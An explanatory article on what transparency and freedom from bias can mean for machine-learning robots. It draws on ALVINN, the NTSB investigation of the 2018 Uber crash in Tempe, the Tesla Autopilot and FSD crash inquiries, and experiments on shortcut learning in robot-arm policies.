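# Transparency and bias requirements for machine learning in safety-critical robots

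## What is asked of a robot that learns from data

Robots that learn from data sense their surroundings, move in them and take at least part of their behaviour from a statistical model fitted to examples. They include self-driving cars, many recent robot arms and the systems that brake a car automatically when a pedestrian steps into the road. Most of these machines are safety-critical systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) uses that term for engineered systems that can physically harm people, property or the environment when they fail.

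Regulators, engineers and trade unions want robots that learn from data to be transparent and free of bias. Both terms have several meanings, so a manufacturer can satisfy a rule under one meaning without addressing the others.

### From sensing to movement

A robot's sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), continuously take measurements. Software uses them to estimate which objects are nearby and where they are heading, then selects a movement, which actuators such as motors and brakes carry out. Engineers can use learned models at any point in the software. The typical self-driving car described by the National Academies committee has eight separate vision components in its perception stage alone. Other robots use a single learned function, called a robot policy, that maps what the robot senses and any instruction it receives directly to its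 next action.

Engineers write a specification of what an ordinary component must do, but for a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification always has gaps.

ALVINN, an early driving system, is small enough to describe completely. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from around 1990, describes how this neural network steered a modified Chevy van. A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. ALVINN took in an image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed the 960 values through five intermediate units, and produced a steering direction from 30 output units. A person provided the examples by driving the van for about five minutes at roughly 4 miles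 per hour. The trained network then processed 25 images a second at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour, so at top speed the van travelled about 36 centimetres between images.

A robot's errors are physical movements, so they can cause harm before anyone intervenes. Medical imaging software, by contrast, commonly gives its reading to a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient and usually has time to question it before acting. The National Academies committee considers that arrangement generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, which requires assurance before deployment and cannot rely on a person stepping in. The committee gives the example of a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object it should move. The resulting injury could not be undone, and no supervisor can review 25 decisions a second to prevent it.

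A robot's actions also change what it senses next, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no effect on which photograph it receives next. If a van trained on careful human driving drifts towards the verge, its camera records the road from an angle missing from the training data. Pomerleau anticipated that, because the human driver kept to the middle of the road, the training data would contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. He therefore shifted and rotated every camera image in software, by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees, to create 14 additional views, each with its own corrected steering direction.

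A robot's actions affect what it later observes, and this feedback can make a good test score misleading. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other has the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that sees the light can score well on recorded drives by braking whenever the light is on. This fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the network itself brakes.

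Giving a network more information can make it better at predicting recorded behaviour but worse at the task itself. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a simulator based on the video game GTA V, which compared two networks that were identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted the recorded driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Both averages had a wide spread, so the collision figures alone would be weak evidence. But de Haan and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately in simpler tasks. When they added a symbol for the previous action to the screen in the game Pong, the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it scored lower when it played the game.

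Researchers disagree about why robots trained to copy an expert can fail. De Haan and colleagues blame the learner's failure to tell causes from effects. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) counters that plain copying would converge on the expert's behaviour if the learner observed every relevant variable and had unlimited data from every kind of situation. On that view, the problem is the shift between the situations in the recordings and those the robot brings about, and engineers should measure that shift and adjust for it. Under either explanation, accuracy on recorded data is poor evidence that a robot will act safely.

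### Four things called transparency

Transparency means that people can get the information they need about how engineers built a system, how it works or what it did. Different people need different information about a robot.

Disclosure by the maker covers the sources of the training data, the test results, the known limits and the incidents so far. Regulators need it to judge whether a machine is safe enough, either before or soon after it goes on sale. They often work from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bystanders also depend on disclosure, because a pedestrian did not choose the robot and has no time at the kerb to study an explanation of it. Public information like that published by crash-test programmes for cars can help her. The National Academies committee wants makers to report crashes and near misses regularly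 to an independent, publicly funded body, as civil aviation already does.

A crash investigator needs a record of the machine's sensor data, the objects its software detected, the commands it sent, and the time of each. This log can show that a car detected a person and braked too late, but it may not show why the model responded as it did.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. It is high for a short list of braking rules and low for a network with millions of weights. Engineers have the most to gain from it, because someone who understands a model can work out what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.

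When a model is too complicated to follow, engineers may use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. A common form is a heat map that marks the parts of an image that most affected the result. The method only approximates the model, so the explanation can be wrong even when it looks reasonable. A model that engineers can follow directly avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation.

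*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, similarly matches explanations to the people who need them. Developers mostly need an explanation of the whole model so they can predict where it will fail, while end users and accident investigators need an explanation of a single decision. Ward adds that some projects must explain an accident afterwards for legal reasons, while others cannot accept any accident and need to predict the model's behaviour. A maker can be very open by publishing every training image and still not know which features of those images influence the robot's behaviour.

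### Four senses of bias

Bias generally means a systematic tendency in data or outputs. In its most technical sense, it means the assumptions that any learner needs to generalise from examples, which researchers call inductive bias. Suppose a braking system receives ten yes-or-no readings, which allows 1,024 different situations, and an engineer supplies the right answer for 100 of them. There are 2 to the power of 924 possible rules that agree with all 100 answers. For any situation outside the 100, exactly half of those rules brake and half do not. The examples alone therefore give no basis for choosing whether to brake in a new situation, and the learning method needs a built-in assumption to decide.

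Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the training finds. Learning therefore requires assumptions that favour some functions over others, and these assumptions are one kind of bias. A familiar one is smoothness, the idea that an input lying between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. According to the National Academies committee, the safety of a learned component depends on some form of this assumption. Another is a tendency towards simple rules, which has a drawback, because the simplest rule that fits the data may rest on a trivial detail of the images. A robot literally "free of bias" in this sense could not learn anything, so the demand makes sense only for the other meanings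 of the word.

Statistical error is the most familiar kind of bias. A distance sensor that overestimates every distance by ten per cent is biased, and so is a detector that performs poorly in fog because its training images came from clear days. Learning methods also tend to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. Engineers can test for such errors wherever they know the right answer.

Bias can also mean that a system makes more errors for one group of people than for another. For a robot that must avoid people, the usual measure is the miss rate, the share of people or objects present that a detector fails to detect:

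miss rate = number missed ÷ number present

If 1,000 people cross in front of a car and its detector misses 130 of them, the miss rate is 13 per cent. If 900 of the 1,000 are adults, of whom it misses 90, and 100 are children, of whom it misses 40, the miss rate is 10 per cent for adults and 40 per cent for children. A fairness audit compares a system's error rates between groups of people to find such gaps. The miss rate does not count false alarms, though, so a detector that reported a person in every image would have a miss rate of zero but be useless on a road.

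Social stereotypes are a separate matter because they can agree with the statistics. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that produces women when asked for a nurse and men when asked for a chief executive. Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so the training data reflect the world. Critics can still fairly object that the output reinforces the pattern. More accurate data would not remove this kind of bias, so somebody has to decide which associations a machine may act on.

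### When a correlation counts as wrong

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not where the system is used. For example, Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because it had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a spurious correlation instead of the feature that matters for the task. The mathematics of how training produces shortcuts is clearest in robot arms that follow instructions.

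Statisticians use the word "spurious" more narrowly, for a link that is not causal and comes from chance or a common cause. The dashboard light fits their definition. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and also lights the indicator. Machine-learning researchers seldom use a causal definition; Bell and Wang found one in only 12 of the 287 papers they read on spurious correlations. The other papers gave four grounds for objecting to correlations, and many gave more than one.

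| Ground | What researchers expect of a model | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | It uses correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | It uses correlations that bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | It avoids socially or ethically harmful correlations | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | It uses correlations that a person would use | 53 (18%) |

Sometimes all four objections apply at once. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token in X-rays. Technicians place the token on the patient, and its position varied between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its link to pneumonia does not carry over to other hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

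ALVINN's ditch is a harder case because a ditch along a road is relevant to where the road runs, and a person on a bad track might well steer by it too. The correlation was dangerous because it did not hold on the return journey, when the ditch was on the other side. The ditch would have been a good guide if Pomerleau had only wanted to drive the road one way.

Bell and Wang observe that researchers who appeal to generalisability rarely state where a correlation has to hold, and no correlation holds everywhere. An inspector therefore cannot check a requirement of "no spurious correlations" until the maker has stated the roads, weather, people and tasks the robot is meant for.

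### The argument for requiring inspection

The demand for transparency predates today's methods. In 1977, Boden asked that programs be "intelligible and explicit". *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, quotes that passage and describes what its author calls a common view, that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it and that being able to look inside allows further checks. The argument for transparency in learning robots has three premises.

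1. A learned system can contain a fault that ordinary tests do not show, and in a safety-critical system such a fault can kill.
2. Inspection would reveal the fault before it does harm.
3. Where inspection would prevent deaths, regulators must require it.

There is good evidence that hidden faults occur and are dangerous. ALVINN gave no sign of trouble until it turned round. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes another of Pomerleau's test drives, in 1991, when a Humvee controlled by a network suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel and avoided a crash. The network had been using roadside grass to find the direction of the road, and this method failed at the bridge.

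The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas safety standards call for failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, since misreading one image does not necessarily make a subsystem fail, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

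The premise that regulators must require inspection is moral and political, and one objection to it is that models people can inspect may be less accurate. Nusser, whom the MIRI essay also quotes, wrote in 2009 that the methods with the best predictive performance are usually hard to interpret, while interpretable ones tend to predict less well. If an interpretable detector misses more pedestrians than an opaque one, a rule requiring interpretability could lead to more deaths. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, raised a different objection in Scientific American: people trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work. This objection is weaker for robots, because society has long experience of how human drivers fail and licenses and insures them accordingly. The objection about accuracy is serious, and the answer to it depends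 on how many faults inspection finds.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that inspection would reveal the fault, which is the one that crashes, experiments and audits can test. Pomerleau's two episodes only partially support it. He discovered ALVINN's reliance on the ditch by analysing the network's intermediate units, which is inspection in the full sense. But he did so after the van had swerved, and the network had only five such units and fewer than 5,000 connections. In the bridge case, he found the cause by extensively testing how the network responded to different images, which is closer to external testing than to inspection.

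Modern networks have millions or billions of parameters, and the National Academies committee calls it impossible to inspect the internals of large models for errors and gaps in coverage. The committee says it is important that engineers can examine which inputs or image regions produced a prediction, so that they can catch shortcuts, but it finds that explanation methods must improve before they can show this reliably. It also mentions a simpler test, which is to change the background of an image, or another detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the output changes. This test requires no explanation of the model, but someone has to think of the right detail to change.

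Even a successful inspection could miss the cause of an accident. The National Academies committee warns that a factory robot's behaviour can be understandable without being safe. Some dangerous faults are also outside the learned model. Engineers may have designed them into the surrounding software, or they may lie in how a company supervises its tests, and even a perfect explanation of the network would not reveal them.

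## Fatal crashes with road users the software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with sensors and driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). From the logs, we can mostly tell what the software had learned, what engineers had written into it and what Uber had left to the person at the wheel. Several crashes of Tesla cars, which are on general sale, raise the same question of what was learned,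 programmed or left to the driver, but there is less public evidence about them.

### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

Uber's software assigned each object detected by lidar, radar and cameras to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software then planned the car's own movement around the predicted paths.

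Engineers had programmed the prediction stage to discard an object's tracking history whenever its class changed and to treat the object as new. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they stood directly in the car's path.

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

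She was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand lane, where the car was. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, with distances calculated from the logged speeds. The NTSB gives distances for two of these moments, and the calculated ones are 2 to 3 metres longer.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (m) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 110 | Vehicle | None |
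| 5.2 | 44.6 | 102 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 82 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 76 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 74 to 52 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
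| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For more than four seconds the software alternated between two wrong predictions, neither of which crossed the car's path. Just after each change of class, it had only one position to work from and could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that the object would stay still. When a class lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it inferred a goal from the class and predicted a vehicle or bicycle travelling along its lane in the same direction as the car.

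The lost history mattered 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software planned to steer to the right around Herzberg, who was now partly in the car's lane. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, the software classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, and the plan no longer worked.

This counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber called this action suppression and told the NTSB it was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when action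 suppression began.

After the second had passed, the software would brake at its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Which of these faults the software had learned

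Most of the faults in Uber's software came from engineers' design decisions. These included deleting tracking history, assigning no goal to people outside crosswalks, delaying the response by one second and not braking merely to soften a collision. Uber reversed all four decisions after the crash, then simulated the same scene with its software of September 2018. According to Uber, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test on its own product, and because it had changed several things at once, the result cannot show which change would have saved her.

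Of the software's errors, the wrong class labels are the most likely to have come from machine learning, and the NTSB explains them in two ways. In one passage, it says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. In its analysis, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the misclassification to the difficulty of identifying objects in general.

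If the classifier had learned to recognize pedestrians only at crosswalks because most pedestrians in its training data were there, that would be shortcut learning. One way to check would be to replay the scene with a crosswalk added and see whether the label changed. The NTSB reports no such test and does not describe the training data. Another, simpler explanation is that a person pushing a bicycle fits badly into the scheme engineers chose, which had one class for pedestrians and another for bicyclists.

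Whatever its cause, the misclassification need not have been fatal. If the software had kept Herzberg's positions for five seconds, it would have had a record of something moving steadily towards the car's lane, however it classified her.

### Whether the car had room to stop

A car that brakes steadily comes to rest within a distance that depends on its speed *v* and its deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

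Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that stretch of road, but Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared.

At the first detection, the car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. It needed about 22 metres to stop with full braking (19.8² ÷ 18), or 28 metres within Uber's limit on braking. It had about 110 metres, which it covered in the 5.6 seconds before the crash.

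The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). The car was already slowing for a right turn, and about 22 metres remained. Stopping would have taken 21 metres with full braking and 27 metres at Uber's braking limit. Full braking might just have stopped the car in time, but only if the brakes had reached full force at once, which real brakes do not. By the end of the one-second delay, about 4 metres remained and the car needed 18 to stop.

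Even without the delay, Herzberg might have died, because Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase its braking. The increase could be no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7, which was longer than the time left. Under that restriction, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit on the increase to 20, and the same calculation then gives an impact at about 22 mph. The 4.4 seconds that the software spent on wrong predictions therefore mattered more than the second it spent waiting.

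These figures assume that the car had to stop before reaching her, but slowing down would also have given her more time to walk clear. Volvo's own emergency braking system might have achieved this. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations on Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

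Volvo's result assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system can avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course. A standard car of the same model, travelling at the same speed, either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber showed that the obstacle was solvable when, after the crash, it moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

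Uber's concern about false alarms was still reasonable. Drivers complain about cars that brake for no reason, and regulators investigate such cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) describes a four-year inquiry that the US regulator closed, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Any threshold for emergency braking trades false alarms against failures to brake when needed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the trade-off is easier.

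### The operator and Uber's safety culture

The NTSB named the operator, rather than the software, in its probable cause for the crash. It found that she failed to watch the road because her phone, which streamed a television show for the whole drive, distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

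An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. Police who went back to the road at the same hour could see a person at the edge of the left-turn lane from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

The operator's inattention also helps explain the crash, but it does not rule out faulty software as a cause. Uber had chosen to make the operator the main protection in an emergency, a job people do poorly. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less often in systems that seldom fail, so an automated car becomes harder to supervise as it improves. The NTSB calls this inattention automation complacency, and found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk nor developed effective measures against it.

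Uber had weakened the supervision. Until the autumn of 2017 it sent two people out in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. From those they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

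The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The clearest effect was that Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, although the company knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also trained operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

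The NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside the company: Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing, but a decorative brick pattern beside them looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced it with rocks. Arizona had not asked Uber for a safety application before the company began testing.

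### Trucks across the road at Williston and Delray Beach

Uber's car was a prototype with a trained employee at the wheel, whereas Tesla sold its Autopilot system to ordinary drivers. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer crossing the highway. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot also hit the side of a crossing semitrailer, at about 69 mph. Neither car braked, and both drivers died. At the deceleration measured in Tempe, the cars would have needed about 61 and 53 metres to stop, which they would cover in less than two seconds at those speeds.

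The Williston car used a camera system from Mobileye. After the crash, Mobileye stated that the automatic braking of that generation was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and would not respond to a vehicle crossing from the side. It planned to add that ability from 2018. The NTSB likewise found in its 2017 report on the crash that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. On this evidence, the designers had left crossing vehicles outside the system's intended use, and the failure can be explained without assuming that the software had learned a wrong correlation. Tesla at first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. If so, there was also a perception error, but the system was not designed to brake for the trailer even if it had detected it.

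Mobileye's statement does not cover the Delray Beach crash, because Tesla had by then replaced the Mobileye system with its own vision software. Tesla told investigators that the car's collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic. Two different vision systems failed in the same way three years apart, which suggests that the cause was the designers' requirements rather than a flaw in one training set. The evidence is not conclusive, since both training sets could have had too few examples of trailers seen from the side.

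The driver at Delray Beach had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. Tesla intended Autopilot for highways without cross traffic, but the car let drivers use it on other roads. The NTSB blamed both crashes on truck drivers who failed to give way and car drivers who relied too much on the automation, and it criticised Tesla for a design that allowed drivers to disengage from driving. For Delray Beach, it also blamed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. In its Tempe report, the NTSB cited Williston and a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, as cases of the same overreliance. After Williston, it had asked six manufacturers for better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention.

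A limit on intended use protects people only if something enforces it. At Williston and Delray Beach, the designers intended a limit and documents described it, but the cars did not enforce it and operated beyond it.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and navigates on ordinary streets under a driver's supervision. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its driving systems in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether that software works.

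NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The inquiry initially covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, when the count stood at nine crashes, one of them fatal. A second NHTSA document with the same title and date opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and adds six more recent incidents for review.

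In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more similar crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

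Nobody can yet calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes among three million cars. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The count also does not show how far the cars drove in fog or glare.

The latest official step is a letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. One concerns two versions of the software that is meant to notice poor visibility. For each, NHTSA wants the size of the training, validation and test datasets, and the number of examples in each that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also wants ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers a warning, together with the threshold for a warning and counts of correct and incorrect results.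 From those counts NHTSA can calculate the software's miss rate for poor visibility, and also how often it raises a false alarm:

false-alarm rate = number of clear cases with a warning ÷ number of clear cases

The answers could show whether the fault was learned. If the datasets hold few examples of dust and the software misses most cases of it, the training data would be the likely cause. But other requests in the letter concern decisions that people made. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks what changes, if any, Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether they affected the number of hazards missed, the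 same trade-off that Uber faced.

Tesla can hardly argue that these conditions are outside the system's intended use, as crossing trucks were for Autopilot. NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common in ordinary driving, and its letter lists public statements from Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. News reports up to early December 2026 mentioned no recall or end to the inquiry, so it is still unclear whether the fault was learned or designed.

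### What a readable model or a fairness audit would have found

The rules that contributed most to the Uber crash were already readable. Each fits in a sentence, and the NTSB explained them without analysing the inside of any neural network. Uber had nobody whose job was to ask how the software, following those rules, would respond to a pedestrian it kept reclassifying.

An interpretable classifier might have helped show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but engineers had simpler ways to discover the danger. They could have counted how often objects changed class in recorded drives. They could also have sent a dummy with a bicycle across a closed course in front of the car, as Thatcham did afterwards. Uber already used motorised dummies to train its operators.

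Disclosure would also have had a fair chance of exposing the flaw, because an outside engineer who read that the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from crosswalks could have objected before the first test drive. The NTSB recommended a similar process to Arizona, in which developers would have to submit an application to test with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would evaluate the application.

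The usual fairness audit, which compares miss rates by age, sex or skin colour, would probably not have found the fault. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so she would have counted as a miss only if the audit required the system to label her a "pedestrian". Even then, nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that her age, sex or skin colour caused the miss. To find the fault, the audit's designers would have had to think of comparing people at crosswalks with people elsewhere, or people on foot with people pushing bicycles.

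For the Tesla crashes, the relevant groups are viewing angles and driving conditions rather than groups of people. Testers could have found the gap at Williston by comparing vehicles seen from behind with vehicles seen from the side, although they could also have learned of it without a test from Mobileye's account of what its system was for. NHTSA's request for error counts in fog, glare and dust is in effect an audit of statistical error by weather and light, not of unequal treatment. Its value depends on whether Tesla labelled those conditions reliably, and Tesla has already told NHTSA that its labelling of crashes has gaps.

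## Robot arms that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

Crash investigators seldom have the data used to train a car's software, so they often cannot tell whether the software learned a faulty response or engineers programmed it. Laboratory researchers can choose the training data, plant a wrong correlation in it and see what the robot does. Recent experiments of this kind mostly use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots.

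### Two cameras and two instructions

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) put a tissue bag, a snack bag and a plate on a table in front of a robot arm and two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the instruction "place tissue bag into the plate" with only the left camera, and 20 of "place snack bag into the plate" with only the right one. Both bags were on the table every time. They then trained π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets, on these recordings.

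The training data paired the left camera view with the instruction to put the tissue bag on the plate, and the right camera view with the instruction to put the snack bag there. When the researchers used the left camera and asked for the snack bag, the arm put the tissue bag on the plate.

In the 40 recordings, the camera angle predicts the right movement as well as the instruction does. A policy that reads the instruction and a policy that uses only the angle would therefore make the same predictions, and nothing in the data favors the first. Testing on more recordings made in the same way would not distinguish them. Only tests on the combinations missing from the training data, A with D and B with C, can show which policy the arm has learned.

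To measure the fault, Xing and colleagues had people score a video of every trial. A trial scored 1 if the arm clearly did the task associated with the camera angle, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, for example if it headed for a point between the two objects. The average score, which they call the degree of shortcut learning, was 0.6 on the swapped combinations, and the arm completed the requested task in only 20 per cent of trials. These figures are rough because the 0.5 score is partly a matter of opinion and there were only ten trials per condition.

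### How much the camera angle gives away

Xing and colleagues divide the factors that vary in a robot's observations into task-relevant ones, such as the instruction and the object's position, which determine the right movement, and task-irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint and the background, which do not. A robot can learn a shortcut when the two kinds are not independent in the training data. This happens easily in robotics because large datasets combine smaller ones from different laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks.

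The strength of the link can be expressed in bits. The entropy of a factor, written H, measures how uncertain its value is: a factor with one possible value has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally likely values has 2 bits. The mutual information of two factors, written I, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. For a task-relevant factor *u* and a task-irrelevant factor *v*, Xing and colleagues use a normalised version:

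normalised mutual information = 2 × I(*u*, *v*) ÷ (H(*u*) + H(*v*))

It is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other.

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints or instructions, and that viewpoint and instruction are independent within each.

1. Knowing the viewpoint tells you which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing else about the instruction, so the mutual information is 1 bit.
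2. The entropy of each factor is its average entropy within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for the choice between them.
3. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets (two factors in each), then H(*u*) + H(*v*) = C/2 + 2.

Dividing 2 by C/2 + 2 gives the result:

normalised mutual information = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

In the experiment with the two bags, each sub-dataset had one viewpoint and one instruction. All four entropies are 0, so C = 0 and the result is 1, the strongest possible link. If each sub-dataset has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely instructions, every entropy is 2 bits, so C = 8 and the result is 4 ÷ 12, or one third.

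The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so the viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset with certainty. Variety helps because the sub-dataset no longer determines the task. A policy that used only the viewpoint would have to guess among four instructions and be right a quarter of the time, so training now rewards reading the instruction. But the policy could still use the viewpoint to rule out half of the eight instructions.

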